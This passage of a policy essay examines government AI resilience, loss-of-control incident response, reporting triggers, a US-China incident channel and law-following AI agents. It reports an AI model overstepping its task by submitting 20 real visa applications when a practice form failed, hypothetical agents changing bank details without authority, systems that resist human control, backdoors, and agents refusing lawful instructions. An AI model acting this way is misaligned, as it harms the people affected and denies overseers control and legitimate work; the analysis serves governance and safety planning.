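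Owning one part of the system doesn't secure the others. Data kept in the country can still be subject to foreign law if an American company holds it. The House of Lords Library cites testimony to the French Senate by Microsoft France's legal director, who could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. A government with its own data centre still needs a model to run there, and it can rely on a foreign developer's model only as long as the developer is allowed to supply it.

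Even the data centres have been difficult to build. OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in April, citing energy costs and regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. In October Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a planned supercomputer in Essex that faced delays to its grid connection, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). Publicly owned projects would need the same electricity, and probably chips from the same foreign manufacturers.

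European companies have mostly chosen performance over control, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. A company can accept the risk of that choice for itself, but a benefits agency would be accepting it for people who cannot go elsewhere.

Governments can roughly calculate how much protection is worth buying. If a cut-off from AI suppliers would cost a government £400 million and has a one-in-20 chance of happening each year, preventing the whole loss is worth about £20 million a year. That might pay for a shared reserve of open-weight models and the staff to run it, but not for training a national rival to the strongest commercial models. Ministers may still want such a rival to gain bargaining power or support industry, but they should then justify the cost on those grounds.

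Several small countries could share the cost of a reserve. They would have to agree in advance how much each would get, because a single export restriction could leave them all needing it on the same day.

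## Government planning for severe AI incidents

A benefits office that loses its AI supplier can fall back on a second one or on manual work, but it cannot see whether other offices have the same problem. Suppose the pensions agency finds its AI agents changing people's bank details without authority. The tax office and two hospitals use the same model and find similar faults, but each organisation treats its own as a local problem. All four could pause their agents within minutes, but only central government is in a position to notice that the faults are related and warn organisations that have not yet found theirs.

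To notice a severe AI incident, a government needs one place that receives reports, and each report needs enough detail, such as the model, its version and what the agent did. The government also needs to agree beforehand on who takes charge, because the cyber agency, the ministry responsible for AI and the department whose service has failed could all claim the job, or each could wait for another to take it. Whoever leads must have the legal power to contain the incident by pausing a model across agencies, and perhaps in private firms.

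Keeping essential services going during a severe AI incident means choosing between them. Each agency can rank its own functions, but none can decide whether pensions or ambulances come first when both need the same engineers. If five agencies all plan to staff their phone lines with the same 600 civil servants, at most one plan will work. The public needs to know which services are running and what to do about a missed payment. They also need a way to recognise genuine announcements, since AI can forge a minister's voice.

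The identity service has to be restored before the offices that depend on it. Afterwards, an independent investigator has to establish what happened, because the agencies and the supplier will have reasons to blame each other.

### Surviving the emergency response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) presents plans for the most severe cases. It uses the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some of these cases are accidental, for example when many systems interact too fast for people to intervene, while others involve a system that actively resists human control.

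For accidents, he favours automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too quickly, because breaking the connection usually stops the problem and operators can soon reconnect. Against a system that resists, officials would authorise stronger measures step by step and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, since the incident could resume if they restored normal service too early.

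He sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic the response has to be. The last column below illustrates what each response could mean for a public body.

| Class | Response | What a public body might have to work without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Measures within a single facility | One supplier's AI model |
| 1 | Restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Cloud services and its own website |
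| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power | Electricity, phones and card payments |

Gruetzemacher's most useful distinction for public institutions is between resilience to the incident and resilience to containment. Resilience to the incident keeps it possible to regain control, for instance by ensuring that people can physically shut down power generation without relying on software. Resilience to containment limits the harm caused by the emergency response itself. For example, a government that disconnects a region's data centres to stop an incident may also stop benefit payments, pharmacies and food deliveries in that region.

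The second kind also affects whether leaders act in time. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, D the damage that containment would then prevent, and C the damage that containment causes. Acting is worthwhile when:

q × D > C

Suppose a shutdown would cost £4 billion and, if the threat is real, prevent £20 billion of damage. Ministers should then wait until they are at least 20% sure of the threat. If reserve payment systems, food stocks and backup power cut the cost of a shutdown to £1 billion, they can act at 5%. If investigators need a day to get from 5% to 20%, these preparations let ministers act a day sooner. Britain's benefits department had some of this resilience in November, since it could take its websites offline while regular payments continued.

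Gruetzemacher puts food, medicines and power first among the preparations. He writes that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and he doubts that government plans would work on a national scale. He also thinks recovery should involve more than restoring equipment, because a country that got its networks back but left emergency powers concentrated in a few hands would have recovered badly.

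The framework is conceptual and includes no simulation or test. It leaves out detection and verification, on which q depends, and Gruetzemacher accepts that the boundaries between his classes are unclear. He also calls the lack of any discussion of international coordination a major limitation, because an incident spread across several countries could be more than any one government could contain. His suggestion that good preparation might deter an AI system from seeking control is speculative. The case for resilience to containment doesn't depend on it, because a government might also cut off networks to stop an ordinary cyberattack.

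### Planning without a forecast

Governments have to decide how much to prepare without knowing how capable AI will become. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) starts from OECD scenarios in which AI progress up to 2030 plateaus, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD assigns no probabilities to these scenarios and considers the evidence too weak to rule any out.

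A government can still compare its options by regret, which is how much more an option costs in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. The invented figures below combine the cost of preparing with the damage from incidents, in millions of pounds.

| Option | Plateau | Slowdown | Continued progress | Accelerated progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare very little | 10 | 30 | 150 | 600 | 340 |
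| Do the basics now and expand if needed | 40 | 50 | 120 | 300 | 40 |
| Prepare fully now | 200 | 200 | 220 | 260 | 190 |

The middle option is best in only one scenario but never goes badly wrong. That result depends on the invented costs, and also on the government expanding its preparations in time, which is the purpose of Xavier's framework. It has six layers:

- **Capability intelligence:** monitoring what AI systems can do, including how long they can work alone
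- **Risk tiering:** classifying each use by type of risk, sector and how far staff can reverse an error
- **Conditional controls:** "if-then" triggers that tighten the rules automatically when something specific happens
- **Defence in depth:** several safeguards together, such as restricted access, logs and review
- **Sociotechnical implementation:** a plan for changes to workflows, training and responsibility in every high-impact project
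- **Learning and revision:** a review every three or six months that covers incidents, near misses and model updates

Xavier intends the triggers to resolve what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may lock in poor rules, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. A trigger lets a government decide on a response while there is time to debate it, and carry it out only if the evidence emerges.

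### One trigger from observation to action

The pensions agency's faults can serve as an example, since Xavier doesn't work through one. Suppose the government has adopted a rule that applies when three organisations report within a week that agents running on the same model exceeded their permissions. For 72 hours, every public body must then have an official approve each action by its agents on that model (level 2).

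| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:10 | Observation | An alert shows an agent changing bank details without permission |
| Monday, 09:40 | Report | The pensions agency sends the model, version and log to a national incident desk |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | Threshold | Reports from the tax office and a hospital bring the total to three |
| Tuesday, 14:30 | Verification | Technical staff confirm that these are three separate events on one model |
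| Tuesday, 15:00 | Action | All public bodies move agents on that model to level 2 |
| Friday, 15:00 | Expiry | The restriction ends unless a named minister renews it |

The threshold determines how often the rule causes needless disruption. Suppose 60 public bodies use the model and each sends one mistaken report every two years, for a total of 30 a year. If the errors are independent and the desk counts reports week by week, a threshold of two would produce a false alarm about six times a year. A threshold of three would do so about once a year, but in a real incident the third report may arrive a day after the second. Verification would catch some of the false alarms. The action also has to be feasible. An office that normally lets agents decide 10,000 claims a day cannot find 71 reviewers at short notice, so it would have to fall back on its minimum service level.

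Triggers based on capabilities have to fire early enough to leave time for preparation. If a government expects serious danger once models can complete tasks of length H, the preparations take m months, and task length doubles every d months, the trigger should be set at:

T = H / 2^(m/d)

Suppose a government must be ready by the time AI models can complete 40-hour cyber tasks, and its preparations take a year. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, the government should start preparing when models can complete tasks of about 14 hours. At the institute's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, it should start at about 7 hours. If the newer estimate is right, a government that kept the older one would have seven months to prepare instead of twelve. It might also struggle to tell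 when models passed 14 hours, since the institute has few tasks that long.

Xavier says he has not tested the framework, and there is no evidence yet that triggers like these make public bodies respond faster or better. Officials could gather some evidence by running exercises in which two teams face the same fictional incident, one with a trigger and one without, and comparing how long each takes to act.

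### Keeping people in command of infrastructure

A trigger can only respond to events that somebody anticipated. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), which focuses on robots and other physical systems, uses a similar point to argue for bounded autonomy in critical infrastructure. AI systems handle variation that resembles their training data, but a crisis may combine failures that have never occurred together. The system may then do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Because almost everything else depends on electricity and communications, such a failure in those sectors can spread widely, much as in Perrow's normal accidents.

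They match the amount of human control to the task:

| Arrangement | Role of people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Set safety limits in advance | Balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Supervise and can take over | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| In the loop | Approve each important action | Restoring service after a failure |
| In command | Set goals, limits and priorities | Managing a large or unexpected crisis |

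An operator may need to switch between these arrangements during one event. Software might isolate a damaged power line before anyone could react, and an engineer might then approve each step in reconnecting it. If there is too little power for everyone, elected or appointed officials have to decide whether a hospital or a water plant comes first, because that choice depends on priorities as well as engineering.

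Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress, too much information and cognitive bias impair human judgement in a crisis, and that a stream of AI alerts can overload operators. They argue that people still do some things better, such as interpreting an unfamiliar situation and weighing moral choices. But they do not directly compare people and AI systems in a real or simulated crisis, so testing is still needed to decide how to divide tasks between people and AI in a particular control room.

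The EU lists public administration among its 11 critical infrastructure sectors. The argument applies best to public administration's digital registers and payment systems. A fast automatic pause is useful there, but someone has to decide whom to pay first when not everyone can be paid.

### What governments have in place

Emergency planners commonly start with national risk registers, which list the main threats to a country, often with an estimate of likelihood and impact. The UK's 2023 register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge, instead of giving it its own worst-case scenario, as it does for acute emergencies such as a pandemic. The chronic category reasonably describes job losses or gradual dependence on suppliers, but it is less useful to a planner who has to work out how many staff and generators a sudden failure would require.

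The main arrangements in the United States, the UK and the EU overlap only partly.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting** | White House demand that AI developers disclose incidents | Planned law requiring essential services and others to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours | AI Act duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents |
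| **Emergency powers** | National Emergencies Act and more specific laws | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations | Mostly left to member states |
| **Technical body** | A centre within NIST | AI Security Institute | European AI Office |

The AI Act's rules on human oversight also cover AI used as a safety component in utilities, road traffic and digital infrastructure, but only from December 2027. The technical bodies can test models and advise ministers, but those powers don't give them authority over a pensions agency in an emergency.

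**Incident reporting** in the United States changed quickly in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and learned of them from Anthropic on 8 October, about five months after the first. This delay was even longer than in the Medicare incident.

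The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, responded that developers must disclose such incidents and repair the harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement. On 15 October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Until that process exists, companies must judge for themselves what counts as an incident.

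The next day three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, and a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies count an action as instructed if it resulted from prompt injection, so the definition excludes a case in which an agent leaks a tenant's address because of a hidden instruction in a letter. The harm to the tenant is the same whatever the cause, so a national desk would need to receive reports of both kinds of incident.

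The task force is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and has 120 days to report on risks and on the government's existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is therefore due in about February 2027. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes it as a group of advisers, so it is unclear whether it would command the response to an emergency. At a meeting on 12 November, its members discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December.

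The United States has many **emergency powers**, but some fit AI incidents better than others. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reviews the main ones. A declaration under the National Emergencies Act gives the president access to more than 130 other legal powers. The one presidents use most often lets them control international transactions, but only in response to a threat that comes substantially from abroad. That would be hard to argue if an American company's model failed in an American data centre.

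The federal cyber agency, CISA, can act quickly. In 2024 it ordered civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable network product within two days. But its orders bind only federal civilian agencies and firms that run systems for them. It could order a federal department to switch off a faulty AI agent, but it could not give that order to a state unemployment office or a private hospital using the same model.

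Exercises are the cheapest way to find such gaps. CISA's cyber defence partnership held two in 2024, in June and September. The June exercise brought together federal security agencies, companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and observers from four allied countries. Both exercises shaped a playbook for sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents, which CISA published in January 2025. Egan and colleagues consider the playbook's definition of an incident a starting point but too narrow, and they don't report how quickly the participants detected or contained anything. They recommend regular exercises with companies and non-profit organisations. A useful exercise could simulate a fault at the pensions agency and measure how long the tax office takes to learn of it.

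Learning from past incidents has been the weakest part of government planning. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major incidents. The board publicly blamed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's cloud on a series of avoidable errors by the company. But its members were part-time and it had no power to compel evidence. It completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues propose a successor for AI with full-time staff and the power to demand documents. Their proposal would also give companies some protection from liability. That protection would need limits, or people harmed by an incident might find it harder to claim compensation.

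By one estimate, a properly staffed federal centre for testing AI would cost $59.2 million a year and employ 100 people. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 financial year.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Such a channel is useful because an AI agent can cross a border faster than diplomats can arrange a call. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that one refers to "super intelligence" and the other to AI.

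The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. But later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. American officials revived the idea of an emergency channel with China in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

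The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is still incomplete. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country first needs a system that requires its own companies to report incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and assign technical staff to share them. A low threshold could overwhelm both sides with minor reports and reveal sensitive information about their AI systems, while a high one could delay a warning until the damage was done. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

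On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in any major military action (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). That agreement lowers a different risk and does not provide a way to warn a hospital in one country that an AI agent from the other has entered its network.

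Rivals have cooperated in this way before. Egan and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on assistance in nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But radiation is easier to attribute than a cyberattack, and a government may hesitate to admit that an intrusion came from its own country's AI.

### Rare catastrophes and present failures

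Public services already fail people every day, so spending on a catastrophe that may never happen is hard to defend. A million pounds set aside for emergency planning could instead be spent on repairing an old benefits system or reducing a tribunal's backlog. Skilled people are even scarcer than money. A third of the British government's cyber security posts are vacant or filled by temporary staff, so assigning a specialist to plan for a loss of control over AI leaves one fewer to repair known flaws.

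However, many of the measures serve both purposes. Suppose a reserve payment system costs £30 million a year and prevents a tenth of the £200 million that ordinary outages cost the country annually, saving £20 million. Suppose also that a severe incident would cost £5 billion and has a one-in-100 chance of happening each year. If the reserve would reduce that damage by 30%, it saves an average of another £15 million a year. The combined benefit of £35 million exceeds the system's cost, although neither benefit would do so alone.

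The one-in-100 figure is a guess, and if the true figure were one in 500, the reserve would not be worth its price. Planners can rely less on such guesses by starting with measures that ordinary failures already justify, such as tested backups, a monitored address for warnings and a rule about who takes charge. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that resilience to containment has benefits beyond AI, because food and power reserves help in other disasters.

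Some of his other proposals have much narrower uses. He suggests, for example, that robots should stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic authorisation built into the hardware. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would do little for someone whose pension is late, and a fault in the authorisation system could itself stop useful machines. The case for funding such measures over others depends on how strong the evidence for loss of control is. He also accepts that it is unclear which organisation could manage so large a programme.

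## Political control of an automated civil service

Emergency plans assume that the people in charge want public services to work as the law intends. But a government can give unlawful orders to services that work perfectly. At present it needs many people to carry out those orders, and some of them may refuse.

Suppose a minister tells the housing office to stop benefits for everyone who attended a demonstration. An analyst has to match police photographs with claimants, a lawyer has to find a pretext, caseworkers have to close the files and a payments officer has to stop the money. Any of them can refuse, resign, tell a journalist or work slowly enough to give a court time to step in.

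### Why an order needs many people

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons why American officials might resist unlawful orders. The law protects them from dismissal for refusing to break it, a later administration could prosecute them if they obey, and they have moral and political commitments of their own.

If an order needs n officials and each independently refuses with probability r, the chance that all of them comply is:

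(1 − r)ⁿ

The table assumes that each official has a 5% chance of refusing and a 2% chance of telling an outsider.

| Officials the order needs | Chance that all comply | Chance that at least one tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 18% |
| 5 | 77% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 4% |
| None (agents that always obey) | 100% | 0% |

An office can therefore lose most of this protection while it still employs people. But real officials influence one another, and if all 20 copied the same colleague, the order would go through 95% of the time. A minister can also replace an official who refuses, so that the refusal only delays the order. On the other hand, one public resignation may encourage others to resist.

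### How agents could remove the obstacle

The protection could disappear gradually, without anyone planning it:

1. Agents prepare decisions and officials approve each one. Staff who have to close 300 demonstrators' files can still refuse.
2. To save money, officials check only a sample. Someone who sees two of the 300 files may not notice what the claimants have in common.
3. One central team takes over the instructions for every agency's agents, because this costs less than having many separate teams.
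4. The minister has the team add a line to the instructions, and the agents close all 300 files overnight.

There are good administrative reasons for each of the first three steps. By the fourth, the minister needs the cooperation of only a few people.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that would carry out such an instruction. It is loyal to whoever it acts for, and obeys the law only when breaking it would probably get that person into trouble. Human officials also fear being punished themselves, but nobody can jail or sue an AI agent.

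They illustrate this with a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine. Losing the medicine permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person. He also cannot sue the medical staff, whom the agent deceived, or the state, which has immunity in this example. The example leaves out a claim against the officials who put the agent in charge, which a court might allow.

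Abuses would also be harder to discover. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq because people inside the government spoke up. AI agents would not do this by default, since their designers would build them to keep government secrets.

These losses would matter most if a leader tried to stay in power illegally. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the military, the police and the bureaucracy, and that people in each may refuse to cooperate. Other workers can make a coup less profitable by refusing to work. Obedient AI agents would weaken both obstacles. The article cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. This scenario remains hypothetical because armies and police forces still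 consist overwhelmingly of people.

### The narrow corridor

A state can also have too little power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe free societies as staying in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates its citizens, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change this balance. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches at least the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

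AGI could push a state towards despotism by making surveillance cheap and concentrating decisions in central software. If AGI systems do what their controllers want, a very small number of people would end up making the decisions unless someone deliberately spreads control more widely. Making agents reliable would therefore not prevent this concentration of power, and might make it worse.

AGI could also weaken a state's ability to govern if private groups adopt it faster than government does. Criminals could use it to create false identities and financial structures that a tax office cannot untangle. A government that keeps people in every job to prevent tyranny may then lose authority to organisations that citizens cannot vote out.

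The corridor metaphor is imperfect because a state could fail in both directions at once. It might watch benefit claimants closely while losing track of large companies. It therefore matters which powers a government automates, as well as how quickly.

### A president's proxy in every office

Officials can obstruct lawful orders too. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, argues in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could remove this practical limit on presidents.

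A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues and leaves the rest to officials. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could predict their opinion on everything else, from wetland permits to organic food labels, and check every memo against that prediction. DiNapoli (2026), replying to Rozenshtein, adds that a model centred on the Oval Office could change how the presidency keeps records.

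Rozenshtein expects AI to extend presidential power in four other ways: more frequent use of emergency powers, mass persuasion, secret military systems too fast to oversee, and enforcement of every rule. Enforcing every rule could be oppressive even if every action were lawful. Suppose the fine for a minor offence is £1,000 and the police catch one offence in 50, so offenders pay an average of £20 per offence. If AI agents catch every offence, the average rises to £1,000, although the legislature has not changed the law.

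The most relevant use of AI so far came in early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. A later email asked staff what they had achieved that week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same method could detect disloyalty but reports no case in which it did.

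He also reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. If that is typical, AI could greatly reduce the number of people who must cooperate to carry out an order, long before agents work alone. But more information doesn't guarantee control. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model correctly identified fake firms, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

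Supporters of strong presidential control can reply that the whole country elects the president, while caseworkers are unelected, so AI agents that faithfully follow the president's policy would make government more democratic. Rozenshtein answers that friction and independent expertise may protect people from tyranny. Both arguments have some force, because an official who delays orders can block an unlawful one under one president and a popular reform under the next.

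### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose political influence without any leader trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. This dependence gives governments and firms a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content.

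AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens even if every system did what its owner wanted. Firms that replace workers would outcompete those that don't, and could use their profits to lobby for rules that favour more automation. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little financial reason to listen to its citizens. Governments also depend on officials, who can refuse orders, so a government that needs caseworkers has to give orders that most of them will accept.

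That point is still distant. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and the federal government still depends mainly on taxes on labour. The future they describe would require AI to replace most human work, while so far only entry-level hiring may have fallen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence.

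Voting may also protect people whose work a state doesn't need. Retired people can't strike, yet governments compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live in societies that still depend on workers, and that elections matter only if someone enforces the result. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Their argument is therefore more useful as a reason to watch tax revenue and staffing than as a forecast.

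### How often officials refuse

Officials also obey orders they should refuse. Staff ran Australia's Robodebt scheme for years despite government lawyers' early doubts. Soldiers committed the abuses at My Lai and Abu Ghraib that others later exposed.

Famous scandals are a poor guide to how often people speak up, because the public doesn't hear about abuses that everyone involved keeps secret. To compare officials with AI agents, a government would need to know how often each obeys the same unlawful order, but the arguments above rely on history and legal reasoning rather than such data. An agency could start to collect it by giving officials and agents the same fictional orders, some clearly unlawful and some disputed, and having independent lawyers judge the results.

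In some respects, AI agents could make abuse easier to prove. A minister can give a caseworker an order by telephone and later deny it, but an agent needs an instruction that a computer can log. The logs offer no protection if only the minister's staff can read them. If an independent body holds them, an inspector can find an instruction about demonstrators, for example, and test what it does.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

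O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The law would place duties directly on agents without making them legal persons. Agents that had not shown they would obey the law could not hold certain government roles, just as a criminal conviction can bar a person from the FBI or the armed forces.

Older proposals for making AI obey the law required programmers to translate each law into code. Language models can read statutes and court rulings directly, and some AI companies already instruct their agents to obey the law. An agent would also have no career to protect, so it might refuse an illegal order that a frightened official would carry out.

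Settling the legal status of law-following AI agents may be easier than the technical task of verifying that they will refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a precedent for their legal status in Spanish law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving agents power, governments should verify that they obey the law even when someone tells them not to. But tests can cover only some of the orders an agent may receive, and they may miss a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes the agent obey a particular person or ignore the law under certain conditions.

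Agents may also refuse lawful instructions. Suppose they receive a million instructions a year, 10 of them unlawful. If they refuse 99% of the unlawful instructions and 0.1% of the lawful ones, they will refuse about 10 instructions correctly and 1,000 wrongly. Staff who override wrong refusals every day may override a correct one out of habit.

Checking only the most dangerous instructions would reduce needless refusals. If all 10 unlawful orders are among 1,000 instructions to use force, detain someone or cut off a whole group, the same agents would make only about one needless refusal a year. But they might then carry out smaller abuses, such as searching the file of an official's neighbour at the official's request.

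A duty to refuse unlawful orders would have to apply to every AI supplier, because a government could otherwise easily switch to one without that duty. During the US government's ban on Claude, several agencies quickly switched to rival models. That dispute was over a company's terms of use, not a proven unlawful order, but it suggests that a government can replace an agent that refuses.

None of the four EU, Canadian and US oversight rules discussed earlier requires an agent to refuse an unlawful instruction. Law-following AI is still a research programme. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without claiming a consensus.

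### Who decides what is lawful

Leaders rarely describe their own orders as unlawful. A minister who wants to cut off demonstrators will probably have a lawyer's opinion that the public order laws allow it. The designers of an agent therefore have to decide whose reading of the law it follows.

| Whose reading the agent follows | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The government's own lawyers | A quick and uniform answer | The leader may have appointed them |
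| The courts | Independence from the leader | A ruling may take years |
| The agent's own reading | An immediate answer without political pressure | The supplier's training shapes it, and every copy may make the same mistake |
| The agent refuses clear violations and refers doubtful cases to a person | Fewer needless refusals | A skilled lawyer can make a violation look doubtful |

The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that guide the rest of the executive branch. In their agenda for that branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform to prevent it from approving harmful uses of AI through biased opinions.

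Courts can be wrong as well. The US Supreme Court upheld the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the harsh reading of childcare benefit law until 2019. An agent that followed either court would have helped carry out the injustice. A human official might have refused on moral grounds, but giving agents a similar freedom would let their suppliers decide which laws are too unjust to apply.

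A delay would be a more modest safeguard. If an instruction affects many people and no court has ruled on it, agents could notify an independent inspector and wait 72 hours before carrying it out. The inspector could ask a judge to suspend the instruction. This would give the courts time to act before the agents finish the work, since later compensation may not undo an eviction. The rule would need an exception for real emergencies, which a leader could try to abuse.

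### Separate systems for courts and legislatures

Judges and legislators need a way to examine what the executive's AI agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest research on agents that automatically obey court orders, answer subpoenas from Congress or report abuses to it. They also ask whether faster development of AI tools for judges and legislators could preserve the balance between the branches. The executive currently has an advantage because it runs more programmes and can act as one body, while Congress has hundreds of members who disagree.

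Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical staff and access to classified systems. He warns that the agencies might come to influence the inspector, and that secrecy rules could keep the most dangerous systems out of view. Automatic reports to Congress would also be a security risk, because an attacker who broke into the reporting channel could read government secrets.

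Separate AI systems should also not share weaknesses. A court's AI tool may make the same errors as the ministry's agent, as in appeals, and may contain the same backdoor if both run on the same model. Judges would therefore still need staff who can read the original documents. The court should also pay for its tool from a budget the ministry does not control, because otherwise the ministry could switch the tool off by cancelling a contract.

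### Published instructions and reserved decisions

Publishing the instructions given to AI agents would let outsiders check whether any instructions are unlawful. The social network X publishes the algorithm behind Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, and Bullock and colleagues credit this openness with building trust. A benefits agency has more reason for secrecy, because fraudsters could study its checks. It could publish most of its instructions and give a court the rest, along with a digital fingerprint of the full set. A judge could then detect a secret change by comparing that fingerprint with one taken from the instructions in the running system.

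The law can also reserve certain decisions for people. An article from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that algorithms explain their recommendations to an official who must formally approve high-stakes outcomes. Rozenshtein warns that such approval could become rubber-stamping. A single approver adds little protection against an unlawful order. If that person has the 5% chance of refusing assumed earlier, the order would still go through 95% of the time.

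It may be better to reserve fewer decisions for human approval and require more people to approve each one. Changing the standing instructions of a ministry's agents could require approval from ten officials in several bodies. On the same assumptions, this would lower the chance of an unlawful change to 60%. The officials would need protection from dismissal and would have to answer personally for what they approved. The requirement would also slow urgent lawful changes, so it is better suited to instructions that direct the use of force or cut off people's income than to those that change the wording of a letter.

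A government could go further and ban AI agents from public administration. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when a ban would be right, but they are sceptical because citizens would lose the benefits of better services. A ban limited to policing, prisons and the military would preserve more of those benefits and still cover the powers a would-be dictator needs most.

Any of these limits is hard to pass because the people who must approve it may expect to use the power themselves. A president can veto a restriction, and Rozenshtein observes that both American parties want presidential power when they hold the office. Legislators could delay the rules until after the next election, so that neither party knows at the time of the vote whose president they will bind.
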